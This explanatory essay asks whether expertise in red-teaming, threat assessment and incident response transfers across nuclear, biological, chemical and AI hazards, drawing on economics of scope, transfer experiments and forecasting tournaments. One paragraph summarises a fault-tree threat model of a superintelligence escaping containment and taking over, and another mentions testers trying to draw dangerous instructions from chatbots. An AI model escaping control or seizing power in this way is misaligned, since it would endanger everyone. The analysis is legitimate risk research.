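# Whether Red-Teaming, Threat-Assessment and Incident-Response Expertise Transfers Across Catastrophic Hazards

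## What is the case for sharing experts across catastrophic hazards, and what is the case against?

A catastrophic hazard is a danger that could kill vast numbers of people and set civilisation back for a long time. Nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are common examples, and many researchers reserve the term "global catastrophe" for events that would kill a tenth of humanity or more. Governments mostly deal with these dangers one at a time, through separate treaties, agencies and professions. Some researchers and former officials would rather treat them together, and some proposals would create a joint body, a single international institution responsible for AI, biological, nuclear and other catastrophic hazards.

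One argument for a joint body is that experts on catastrophe are scarce and much of their work is similar across hazards, so one staff could perhaps serve several. This depends on how well their skills transfer from one hazard to another.

### The work and the terms

The experts in question do four kinds of work. Red-teaming means testing a system, plan or judgement by having a team act as its adversary or critic. For example, hired intruders might try to talk their way past the guards at a nuclear store. Threat assessment means judging who or what could cause a catastrophe, how, how likely it is and how bad it would be. An analyst might assess whether a particular extremist group could make a nerve agent. Horizon scanning means searching systematically for early signs of new dangers. A panel of biologists might meet every year to list new techniques that could make a dangerous virus easier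 to build. Incident response means detecting, containing, managing and investigating a harmful event once it has begun, for instance by tracing everyone who met a technician infected in a laboratory accident.

The older hazards are collectively called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). American agencies use the term more or less interchangeably with "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), which Franklin, in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, thinks can hamper their coordination. Neither term includes AI, and an essay in the defence analysis magazine War on the Rocks expresses doubt that either can be stretched to cover emerging technologies.

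Transfer is the use of a skill learned on one kind of problem to do better on another. Near transfer is to a similar problem, such as from chemical to biological decontamination, and far transfer is to a dissimilar one, such as from guarding plutonium to testing a chatbot. How much transfer to expect depends on how much of the skill is domain knowledge and how much is general method. Domain knowledge is what a specialist knows about one hazard, including hands-on skill that is hard to write down. A general method is a procedure that someone can state without naming a hazard. For example, Public Safety Canada's *All Hazards Risk Assessment Methodology Guidelines 2011-2012* set out one method of assessing risk for every federal institution to apply to the risks in its own mandate, while specialists stay in their own institutions.

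### The argument for sharing

The case for sharing experts begins with the all-hazards approach to ordinary disaster planning. Floods, fires and earthquakes all leave people in need of shelter, medical care and reliable information, so planners often prepare for those common needs first and for the particular cause second. Rumtin Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, extends this approach to global catastrophes. According to the institute's summary, he argues that different global catastrophes often call for similar responses, so governments would prepare more efficiently by preparing for them together. He distinguishes overarching policies, which manage the whole set of risks at once (for example, a common system of monitoring and warning), from cross-cutting policies in fields such as health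 or infrastructure, which address several risks.

All of that concerns what governments should do and leaves open who should do it. A country could adopt one warning protocol and still employ virologists to watch for viruses and physicists to watch for bombs. The case for sharing experts contains three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others: the same staff could work on several hazards, the same methods suit all rare and severe events, and a shared search would catch new dangers that separate searches miss.

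The closest thing to a worked-out plan for shared staff is in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a set of proposals to the British government from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It recommends a permanent red team of security-cleared "seasoned experts", at an estimated £800,000 a year, to run exercises on a cyber attack against infrastructure, the loss of a major cloud provider, the release of a virus and a long cut-off from the internet. It also warns that red-teaming can create a false sense of security, especially when the team doesn't know the institutions or issues. *Future Proof* does not explain how one team on that budget would know enough about both viruses and cloud computing, which seems to be the central difficulty with the case for sharing staff.

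The rest of their design keeps specialists apart. Units of two to six civil servants would sit inside ordinary departments, each responsible for particular extreme risks. An Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer would oversee them, and an independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit and red-team the departments' work. This would all cost about £8.3 million a year. Ord and colleagues insisted that the small units belong fully to their departments, and they recommended a separate lead body for biological threats and a separate capacity to track progress in AI. They wanted a strong centre mainly for accountability, arguing that without a Chief Risk Officer, nobody is responsible for risk management as a whole and urgent business displaces it. That argument is reasonable, but it requires only limited transfer of skills between hazards. A central office can demand a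 pandemic plan from the health department without being able to write one, though it needs somebody who can judge whether the plan is good.

Another argument for sharing staff is that it saves money through economies of scope, which exist when one organisation can do two jobs for less than two separate organisations would spend on them. This argument also assumes that the same staff can do both jobs.

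The claim about methods has more behind it. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, proposed to put every such risk into one study and ask the same questions of each: what the risks are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them, and by how much. For comparing actions they offered a formula for expected cost-effectiveness:

ECE(a) = X · [P(\*) − P(a)] / C(a)

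Here P(\*) is the probability of global catastrophe if nobody acts, P(a) is the probability after action *a*, C(a) is the cost of the action, and X is the severity of the catastrophe. If X is the same for every catastrophe, it drops out of the comparison. Suppose, using invented figures, that a nuclear measure costs $1 billion and lowers the probability by 0.10 percentage points, while a measure against engineered pandemics costs $200 million and lowers it by 0.05 points. The pandemic measure then lowers the probability two and a half times as much per dollar. Making that comparison requires someone to assess both hazards on one scale, which is probably the best reason to have some analysts who work across hazards.

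The formula still needs probabilities, and their quality varies widely between hazards. Baum and Barrett compare asteroids with a hypothetical takeover by artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people. For asteroids, analysts have Newtonian mechanics, a record of past collisions and surveys of the sky. One group used the possible sizes, speeds, angles and densities of asteroids to calculate that one only 300 metres across could release 200 megatons of energy, the group's threshold for a cataclysm. Earlier work had put the minimum diameter at a kilometre.

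There was no such record for superintelligence, since nobody had built one. Baum and Barrett used a fault tree, a standard engineering diagram that starts from the disaster and works back through the conditions that must all hold for it to happen. One main branch covers how the system gets built, escapes containment and gains the capacity to take over. The other covers why it would use that capacity catastrophically: its designers fail to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. They found the tree useful for laying out assumptions but conceded that any numbers attached to it would often be very uncertain. So a general method carried over from engineering to AI, and the two researchers who built the tree were also working on other catastrophes, but they could not bring over the evidence needed to fill it in.

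British experience before Covid-19 offers support for both sides. Ord and colleagues criticised the national risk assessment for tending to leave out future and low-probability risks of every kind, which looks like a general fault that could be remedied across hazards. The public risk register listed a toll of up to 100 deaths for an emerging infectious disease other than influenza. But Ord and colleagues also noted that planners had prepared for influenza and were unprepared for a coronavirus, with no plan for a lockdown. If preparation for one respiratory virus helped so little against another, there is reason to be cautious about expecting it to help with a nuclear accident or a rogue AI system.

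Advocates of shared scanning worry mostly about dangers that no agency is responsible for. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* contrasts South Korea, where an institution has an explicit role in identifying emerging risks, with Ireland, where separate departments assess them and may leave overlaps or gaps. Other dangers involve two hazards at once. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* gives the example of AI-assisted cyber attacks on old nuclear command systems, which could lead a government into a nuclear exchange by mistake. Specialists in only nuclear weapons or only AI may know too little about the other field to assess such a danger.

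There is good evidence of gaps, but a gap doesn't always mean that scanners failed to see a danger. In New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticised a draft government briefing on long-term hazards for concentrating on familiar local ones and leaving out nuclear conflict, very large volcanic eruptions and bioengineered pandemics. Those dangers were already known, but the officials had drawn the scope too narrowly. A wider remit would fix that without a new mix of experts.

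### The argument that the hazards differ too much

The opposing view predates the debate about AI and grew out of complaints about the category "weapons of mass destruction", which groups nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Panofsky (1998), in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, argued that the three differ so much in lethality, available defences, military use and law that lumping them together makes each harder to control. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of “WMD”*, announced that the Carnegie Endowment's survey of the world's arsenals would drop the phrase because it confused officials and the public and helped to justify bad policies. Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, argued that everyone else should drop it too, and cited an earlier survey that had found more than 40 definitions.

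They were criticizing a label, and none of them was writing about who should staff an international agency. But the differences they listed are relevant to experts' daily work.

The people managing a nuclear explosion would need to know different things from those managing a biological attack, starting in the first hour. A nuclear explosion immediately does damage that medicine cannot undo. A biological attack may go unnoticed for days while the infection incubates, and the outcome then depends on the microbe, the weather, and the ability of hospitals to treat victims and stop contagion.

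The likely perpetrators differ as well. Panofsky judged nuclear terrorism unlikely without state backing, because building a bomb takes so much infrastructure, and he saw strict control of weapons and fissile material as the only technical safeguard. He considered chemical and biological terrorism a clear danger. Most of the ingredients have legitimate civilian uses, so prevention has to rely largely on intelligence, infiltration and police work. An analyst trained to account for every kilogram of plutonium would find no comparable material to track in biology.

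The differences in evidence may matter most for threat assessment. Military planners can predict fairly accurately what a nuclear warhead will do to a hardened target, whereas for biological weapons Panofsky found no operational experience and few test data. Enemark gives an example of analysts overlooking this difference. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated how many people different weapons would kill in a city the size of Washington. It estimated 570,000 to 1.9 million deaths from a one-megaton hydrogen bomb, and 130,000 to 3 million, depending on the weather, from 100 kilograms of anthrax spores spread efficiently from an aircraft. The office admitted that its assumptions were "somewhat arbitrary", but officials and academics went on citing the figures, typically without the caveat, as if both ranges were equally well founded. There was far less evidence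 for the anthrax estimate. An accidental release from a Soviet military site in 1979 had killed around 70 people, and the letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five. Presenting both estimates on the same scale made the anthrax figures look more reliable than they were, and applying Baum and Barrett's formula across hazards carries the same risk.

Panofsky, one of the critics, observed that masks and protective clothing can work well against both chemical and biological agents, and that the same intelligence and police work helps prevent attacks with either. That suggests near transfer between these two families of weapons, but not to nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* defends the category itself on the grounds that treaties on outer space and the seabed rely on it and that the wider effort to control these weapons ranks among the most successful in arms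 control. This is a fair point about law and norms, but it is weaker support for sharing expertise, because much of that success came through separate treaties, with nuclear and chemical inspectors working for different organisations.

AI differs even more from the other hazards. A trained model is software that people can copy, and in Baum and Barrett's fault tree the danger comes from the system's own goals, which anthrax and warheads don't have. But the difference is smaller for some AI risks. A biologist's knowledge, for example, is directly relevant to the risk that a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon.

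### What would count as evidence

No joint body for these hazards exists, so all the evidence about sharing experts across them is indirect. It comes from experiments on skill, smaller disasters, and national organisations that combined some of the work, such as the US office that merged several CBRN programmes. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first published in 2019, found a patchwork of institutions and no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks or to foresee them. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff, while the biological weapons convention had a support unit of three people. Scientists in national space agencies and research institutes did most of the work on asteroids.

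Testing the claim that staff can work across hazards means comparing people trained on one hazard with both capable newcomers to another and specialists in it. If they do better than the newcomers, some skill has transferred. To replace the specialists, they would have to come close to the specialists' level, which is a much harder test. It would count against the claim if experts working outside their own field did no better than newcomers, or if organisations that formally merged their work on different hazards still kept a separate group of specialists for each.

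The methods claim doesn't require specialists to change fields. It would gain support if specialists in several fields judged better with a common procedure than without it. It would lose support if analysts had to rebuild the procedure from scratch for each hazard, or if the answers depended almost entirely on who supplied the inputs. Catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts of them directly, so researchers have to use shorter-range questions and lesser events, which always leaves some doubt about whether skill at those extends to the worst cases.

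The best evidence that sharing experts improves scanning would be a mixed group that flagged a real danger before specialists working separately did, without also raising many false alarms. A list that only pooled what members already knew would be weak evidence. The benefit is hard to test because it often takes years to confirm a warning, and if people act on the warning, the danger may never appear.

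Merged organisations are the closest thing to a direct test of whether sharing experts works, but their results are hard to interpret. A merged organisation may fail because it lacks money or competent leadership, or succeed because its specialists keep doing much the same work as before.

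## How much could a joint body save by sharing staff?

A joint body would save money by sharing staff only if there were economies of scope between its hazards. The economists who coined that term, Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*, had firms in mind, but the test works for any organisation:

C(a, b) < C(a, 0) + C(0, b)

Here *a* might be readiness for a nuclear emergency and *b* readiness for an epidemic. C(a, b) is what one body spends to provide both, and the terms on the right are what two bodies spend to provide one each. If separate bodies would cost $50 million and $30 million a year, a joint body has economies of scope when it does the same work to the same standard for less than $80 million, rather than saving money by doing less.

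A joint body can save only by sharing something that both kinds of work can use. The most obvious saving would come from sharing responders who would otherwise be idle between emergencies in their own field. Separate bodies also duplicate support staff such as lawyers, translators and accountants. Each runs its own training courses, some of which may overlap, and pays for secure premises and security clearances. Some of these are easier to share than others. One guarded meeting room can serve everybody, but a laboratory built to contain viruses is not suitable for storing plutonium.

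Data on large companies suggest that sharing ordinary overheads wouldn't save much. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, used surveys from 1974 to 1977 in which more than 400 large American manufacturers a year separated what each line of business used from what the whole firm shared. Two-thirds of the firms reported shared capital and management. Koh and Raval estimated that halving these shared inputs would lower a firm's revenue by 3.4% on average. When they simulated mergers between firms whose products didn't overlap, pooling the shared inputs raised revenue by only 1.5% to 2.4% on average. Manufacturers in the 1970s are a distant comparison, and they didn't keep teams on standby for disasters, which is where a joint body would hope to save most. Still, anyone who expects large savings from shared managers and buildings would need to explain why a joint body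 would gain so much more than these firms did.

With three or more hazards, it may be cheapest to merge some and leave others out. Mintz's *A Note on Multiproduct Economies of Scale and Economies of Scope* gives an example with three products. At one unit of each, three separate producers spend 3 in total. Joining two of the products lowers the total to about 2.67, and joining all three lowers it to about 2.63. When every output doubles, separate producers spend 6, the partial merger costs about 4.67, and the full merger costs 7. Mintz suggests that managers or equipment may not suit an additional product line. The equivalent here might be one body for chemical and biological weapons, where Panofsky saw some common protective equipment and police work, and a separate body for nuclear weapons.

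Bodies could also lend each other staff without merging. Wernerfelt proposes in *The Existence and Nature of Multi-business Firms* that firms combine businesses because this lets them make better use of resources that they can't rent for short periods. It is easy to borrow a translator for a month but much harder to borrow a security-cleared responder who has practised with the team's equipment. The case for a merger is therefore stronger for such responders, provided they would be useful on the other hazard.

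### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose four hazards each have a 10% chance a year of causing an emergency, independent of the others, and each emergency needs 30 responders. Four separate bodies would keep 30 each, or 120 in total, and most of them would rarely have an emergency to work on. In about 66% of years there would be no emergency, and in another 29% there would be just one.

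If all responders were in one pool and any of them could work on any hazard, 60 people, half the staff, could cover two emergencies at once. The pool would fall short only if three or four emergencies occurred in the same year. The chance of exactly three is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.36%, and the chance of all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so the pool would fall short in about 0.4% of years, or roughly once in 270 years. This somewhat overstates the risk because it treats all emergencies in a year as simultaneous, and many would end before the next began.

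The assumption that anyone can work on anything is doing most of the work here. Suppose instead that 20 of each 30 responders must be specialists in the hazard, and only the other 10 can move between hazards. The joint body then needs 20 specialists for each of the four hazards, plus enough generalists for two emergencies:

4 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 100

The saving drops from 50% to 17%. In general, if *s* is the share of each team who must be specialists, a pool that covers two emergencies saves (1 − *s*)/2 of the original staff. The table shows the savings for this pool and for one large enough to cover three emergencies at once.

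| Specialists in each team of 30 | Staff to cover two emergencies | Saving | Staff to cover three emergencies | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 80 | 33% | 100 | 17% |
| 20 | 100 | 17% | 110 | 8% |
| 30 | 120 | 0% | 120 | 0% |

The frequency of emergencies matters much less to the saving. If each hazard had a 5% chance a year instead of 10%, the pool of 60 would fall short in only about 0.05% of years, but the joint body would save the same number of posts. The share of specialists matters however rare the hazards are, and later sections examine how large it is.

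The cost of training generalists offsets some of the saving. In a pool that covers two emergencies, each generalist replaces two specialists in separate bodies, so the pool saves money as long as a generalist costs less than twice as much as a specialist to train and employ. In a pool that covers three emergencies, three generalists replace four specialists, so the saving would disappear if learning to work on all four hazards made each generalist a third more expensive.

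The example also assumes that emergencies are independent, which they may well not be. A major war could bring nuclear, chemical and cyber attacks together. Suppose a common cause sets off three emergencies at once in 2% of years, and the original odds apply in the other 98%. The 60-person pool would then fall short in 2% + 98% × 0.37%, or about 2.4% of years, which is roughly once in 42 years. When three emergencies struck together, it would have only 60 of the 90 people it needed. The pool of 100 would fall short equally often, but by only 10 people, because each hazard would keep its own specialists. The four separate bodies would have enough responders every time.

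The recent experience of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows that a pool of staff can run short just when several places need it. FEMA sends staff from one region to another as needed, and hurricanes tend to arrive in the same few months. In 2024, Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the Southeast less than two weeks apart. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, FEMA sent out 13,500 employees, more than ever before, and some of them were not fully trained. By November, only 4% of its field disaster workforce was still available. Catastrophic fires broke out in Los Angeles in January, and GAO later reported that FEMA began the 2025 hurricane season with just 12% available. Pooling wasn't the only cause of the shortage, since FEMA had been losing staff for years through burnout and resignations. It also deals with far more emergencies than a body for global catastrophes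 would.

The example also fits existing institutions poorly because it assumes that separate bodies already keep 30 responders each. The support unit for the biological weapons convention had three people when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the field, and a merger can't save money on responders who were never employed. Smaller bodies would more realistically gain access to more help, perhaps at a higher total cost, and an advocate of a joint body should probably argue for it on those grounds.

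### Specialists and the cost of coordinating them

The example takes the number of specialists as given. Economists have asked why people specialise as much as they do, and their answers bear on whether a joint body could get by with fewer specialists. In the model that Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, present, a team of *n* people divides a job into *n* equal parts, and each member masters one part. The net output of each member is

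y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is what each member produces before coordination costs, and it rises with *n* because people who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them. H is general knowledge. C is each member's share of coordination costs, and it also rises with *n* because larger groups of specialists have more chances to misunderstand each other, shirk or hold up each other's work. The team is at its best size when one more specialist would raise C as much as B.

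They give examples from medicine. A full-time surgeon is better at surgery than a doctor who operates occasionally, partly because of practice and partly because the surgeon has more reason to study it. Most paediatricians, though, don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to go from one specialist to another to find out. Specialists do treat childhood cancer and liver disease, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

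Work on catastrophes has features of both. Nobody gets regular practice at responding to nuclear explosions, so one of the surgeon's two advantages largely disappears, and a specialist in a very rare event may be less far ahead of a capable generalist than a surgeon is. The other advantage, study, remains, and for nuclear or biological weapons it takes years. Becker and Murphy also note that more people take joint degrees in law and economics than in medicine and economics, because medical training costs so much more. By the same reasoning, training a chemical-weapons specialist in biological decontamination would make sense, but few people would have the time to become experts in both virology and machine learning.

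Two implications of the model count against a joint body staffed mainly by generalists. First, the efficient amount of specialisation rises as knowledge grows. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15% of American physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in recent years. Expertise in AI or engineered viruses will probably divide too as those fields grow. Second, putting experts in one building might make it easier for them to work together. If it did, C would rise more slowly with *n*, and the best response would be to hire narrower specialists. The joint body might still do better work, since its virologists and AI researchers could consult each other more easily, but it wouldn't need fewer of either.

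### How much of the work is routine?

Generalists look more useful in the model that economist Luis Garicano sets out in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). Because learning takes time and effort, most workers in the model learn to solve only the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, who spend their time on these exceptions. Many workers can then draw on a specialist's knowledge without having to acquire it themselves.

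How much work each specialist can support this way depends on the share of problems that are routine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialist can deal with 20 problems a week. If generalists can solve 80% of incoming problems, one specialist can support a staff that handles 100 a week. If they can solve only 20%, that number falls to 25. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of later research by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, describes the empirical evidence as at an early stage but so far consistent with many of the theory's main implications. That research is about firms and economies, though, where the same problems come up often enough for workers to learn how to solve them.

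Catastrophes are rare, so hardly anything about the worst cases could be routine in Garicano's sense. A joint body would spend most of its time arranging exercises, vetting staff, keeping records, answering governments' questions and checking reports that turn out to be harmless. A task is worth giving to a generalist only if it is both common and similar across hazards. Much of the administrative work meets both conditions, but checking reports is harder to share. Laboratory staff might test suspicious powders every week, until the work was thoroughly routine, without learning how to investigate a missing radioactive source.

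A large emergency also creates some work that this body rarely does but other organizations do often, such as arranging transport, shelter and public information. People can learn those skills in ordinary disasters, but how far they carry over is a separate empirical question.

Garicano's argument applies best when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem. After a nuclear explosion, everyone would know to call the nuclear specialists, and going through generalists first would only cause delay. But if several hospitals reported unexplained deaths, the cause might be a poison, an infection or a hidden source of radiation, and the governments involved would not know which specialists they needed. A shared duty desk could save them from approaching three agencies in turn. Its staff would need to know a little about every hazard and whom to call.

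A duty desk staffed by generalists works only if they can recognise which problems are beyond them, and that takes some specialist knowledge. A new infection can look like influenza in its first patients, and a duty officer who mistook it for influenza would have no reason to refer it to a specialist. The joint body could reduce that risk by having specialists write the referral rules and review a sample of the cases the desk had closed, but that would use some of the specialist time the desk was supposed to save.

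## What do experiments show about expert skill outside its home field?

The number of specialists a joint body would need depends on how much an expert in one hazard could do on another. In more than a century of research on transfer, using much simpler skills than work on catastrophes requires, psychologists have usually found that people improve at what they practise and little else. Research on forecasting, however, has found that generalists often predict world events about as well as specialists do.

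### Training on one task and testing on another

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested people on one task, trained them on another until they improved, and then retested them on the first. One version tested whether practice at marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s* made people better at picking out other kinds of words.

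In another version, six people estimated the areas of paper shapes by eye, with three squares of known size in front of them for comparison. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. After one to two thousand guesses, their average error on these rectangles was about 4 square centimetres or less.

The training helped much less with triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size. Two of the six people got worse at them. One person's average error fell from 11.6 to about 3.3 on the test rectangles but rose from 17.0 to 20.0 on other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements".

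One participant did far better than the rest on the unfamiliar shapes, cutting average error from 28.0 to 5.2. This person had noticed a constant error in one direction and made a habit of correcting for it, which works for circles as well as rectangles.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the experiment had only six people and no untrained group for comparison. Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured only test performance, so the training might still have helped people learn the other task faster. If that holds for experts, a former nuclear inspector might be no better than a newcomer on the first day in a virus laboratory but learn the work sooner. This would help a permanent institution with time to retrain its staff, but not someone who has to respond to an emergency next week.

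Judging circles is still very similar to judging rectangles. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) proposed a way to grade how far a skill has to transfer. They considered the time between learning and use, and how much the field of knowledge, place, purpose, social setting and form of the task change. They also asked whether people had to transfer a fixed procedure or a broad principle, and whether they had to realise for themselves that it applied. Under this scheme, a chemical-weapons inspector who moves to a biological laboratory faces a smaller change than one who moves to testing chatbots, because the two kinds of inspection share a purpose and many procedures.

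Later experiments have mostly found little transfer to dissimilar tasks. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2019) combined earlier reviews of memory exercises, video games, and music and chess lessons. Once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results, the average benefit on dissimilar tasks was about zero. This result probably understates how well expertise transfers between catastrophic hazards. The programmes try to improve general mental ability by training a quite different skill, whereas a chemist who starts work on biological weapons already knows some of the relevant science.

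### Patterns and analogies

Research on chess helps explain why so much skill stays in one field. Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a chess master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that these patterns let the master find a good move without calculating every possibility, and that strong players need about a decade of serious play to collect them. In Chase and Simon's best-known experiment, masters remembered positions from real games far better than beginners did, but they lost almost all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. To the extent that a virologist's skill consists of such patterns, it will be of little use in a nuclear accident.

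Broad principles ought to transfer better. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested this with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before trying the puzzle, some students read a story about a general attacking a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on every road, so he split his army into small groups that converged from all sides.

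Among students who read this story and were told that it might help, 76% found at least part of the converging solution, compared with 8% of students who were given no story. When the general instead used the same manoeuvre to stage a parade for a dictator, 49% solved the doctor's problem. Both stories contained the same solution, so the match between the story's problem and the doctor's affected how many students solved it.

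Students did much worse when they had to notice the connection themselves. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise the story of the attack along with two irrelevant ones. Eleven of the 12 students given a hint solved the puzzle. Only three of the 15 without a hint did, and two of those three said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the story of the attack about equally well. In one group given only the story of the attack, 41% solved the puzzle unprompted and another 35% did so after a hint.

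Other researchers describe the same pattern. Pedone (2001) reports that in Gick and Holyoak's studies, typically about 10% of people solved the problem without reading a story first, 30% solved it after a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people transfer solutions unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

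The participants were students solving puzzles in a few minutes, and experienced professionals may be better at noticing useful parallels. But if professionals have the same difficulty, a joint body could help by supplying the hints. For example, a nuclear safety engineer who sat in on the planning of a virus laboratory might recognise a problem that reactor designers had already solved. The virologists would then apply the solution themselves, so nobody would have to change fields.

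But a hint helps only if the analogy fits, and the experimenters knew which story did. In another experiment, students first devised their own plans for the general. Ten of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road went on to suggest spreading the doctor's rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading them out doesn't work, because the rays would still harm healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Students who had read about the attack also proposed fewer alternatives, an average of 1.17 against 2.12 for those without a story. An expert from another field could likewise lead colleagues to a poor solution, or stop them looking for a better one.

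### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

Kahneman documented errors in human judgement, while Klein studied the successes of professionals such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In their account, people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain dependable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that decision-making expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

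Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that a few of their cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An excellent nurse from an adult ward could therefore go wrong in a neonatal one by relying on experience. The two jobs look so similar that a manager might expect the skill to carry over.

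No catastrophe itself meets both conditions, because nobody has had repeated experience of nuclear war or AI takeover to learn from. Some of the work around each hazard comes closer. The physical effects of a nuclear explosion are fairly regular, so a good simulator could teach people something about them. A government's decision to start a nuclear war is less regular, and Kahneman and Klein regard political events in the distant future as practically unpredictable.

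Doctors who investigate outbreaks see many of them and often learn within days or weeks whether they were right. That experience should help with a natural epidemic, though an engineered virus might not follow the usual patterns. A tester who tries to make a chatbot reveal dangerous instructions finds out almost at once whether the attempt worked. But developers replace their models so often that what the tester learned may soon be out of date. These tests also don't show whether a much more capable system would try to take power.

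Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at only part of what they do. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. It follows that nuclear expertise and biosecurity expertise are each a set of skills rather than a single one. Kahneman and Klein also cite an earlier review that found expertise in astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts but poor performance by experienced intelligence analysts, which suggests that experience may not make people good at threat assessment even within one hazard.

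People are also poor judges of where their own skill ends. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, and that professionals who succeed at one task can become overconfident about another. But they noticed that some professionals, such as engineers and weather forecasters, tend to decline questions outside their competence. These professionals have standard methods, get clear feedback and bear the consequences of their mistakes. A joint body might do well to recruit from such professions for any duty desk that decides when to call a specialist.

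### Forecasting, where generalists do better

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a long study of experts' predictions about politics and economics. The experts made forecasts inside and outside their own specialities, and specialists were no more accurate than experts from other fields. Kahneman and Klein add that Tetlock's experts did no better on long-term political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. They think this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

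If they are right, Tetlock's result isn't good evidence that expertise transfers. Specialists and outsiders can be equally accurate because the outsiders have a skill that works everywhere, or because nobody has any skill at that task. Specialists add little to the forecast either way, but paying generalists to make it is justified only if they have a skill that works everywhere.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the comparison to catastrophic hazards. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their estimates, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than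 5,000 survivors.

The totals in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures appear in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

| Chance by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
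| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Experts were nearly six times as worried as superforecasters about an AI catastrophe and twice as worried about a nuclear one. Experts ranked engineered pathogens as the third most likely cause of a catastrophe, after AI and nuclear war, while superforecasters thought natural pathogens were more dangerous than engineered ones. The biological comparison is weak because only 14 specialists answered the survey before the tournament and only seven answered the one after it.

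*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The specialists may have known things they couldn't get across to outsiders. Or people who already fear a hazard may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The institute had also put the questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below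 the median participant. A joint body would want forecasters who are more accurate than newcomers and about as accurate as specialists, and the superforecasters were both on short-range questions.

Experts and superforecasters scored equally overall, but the results differed greatly by subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. One of the four was AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. But the experts did worse on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

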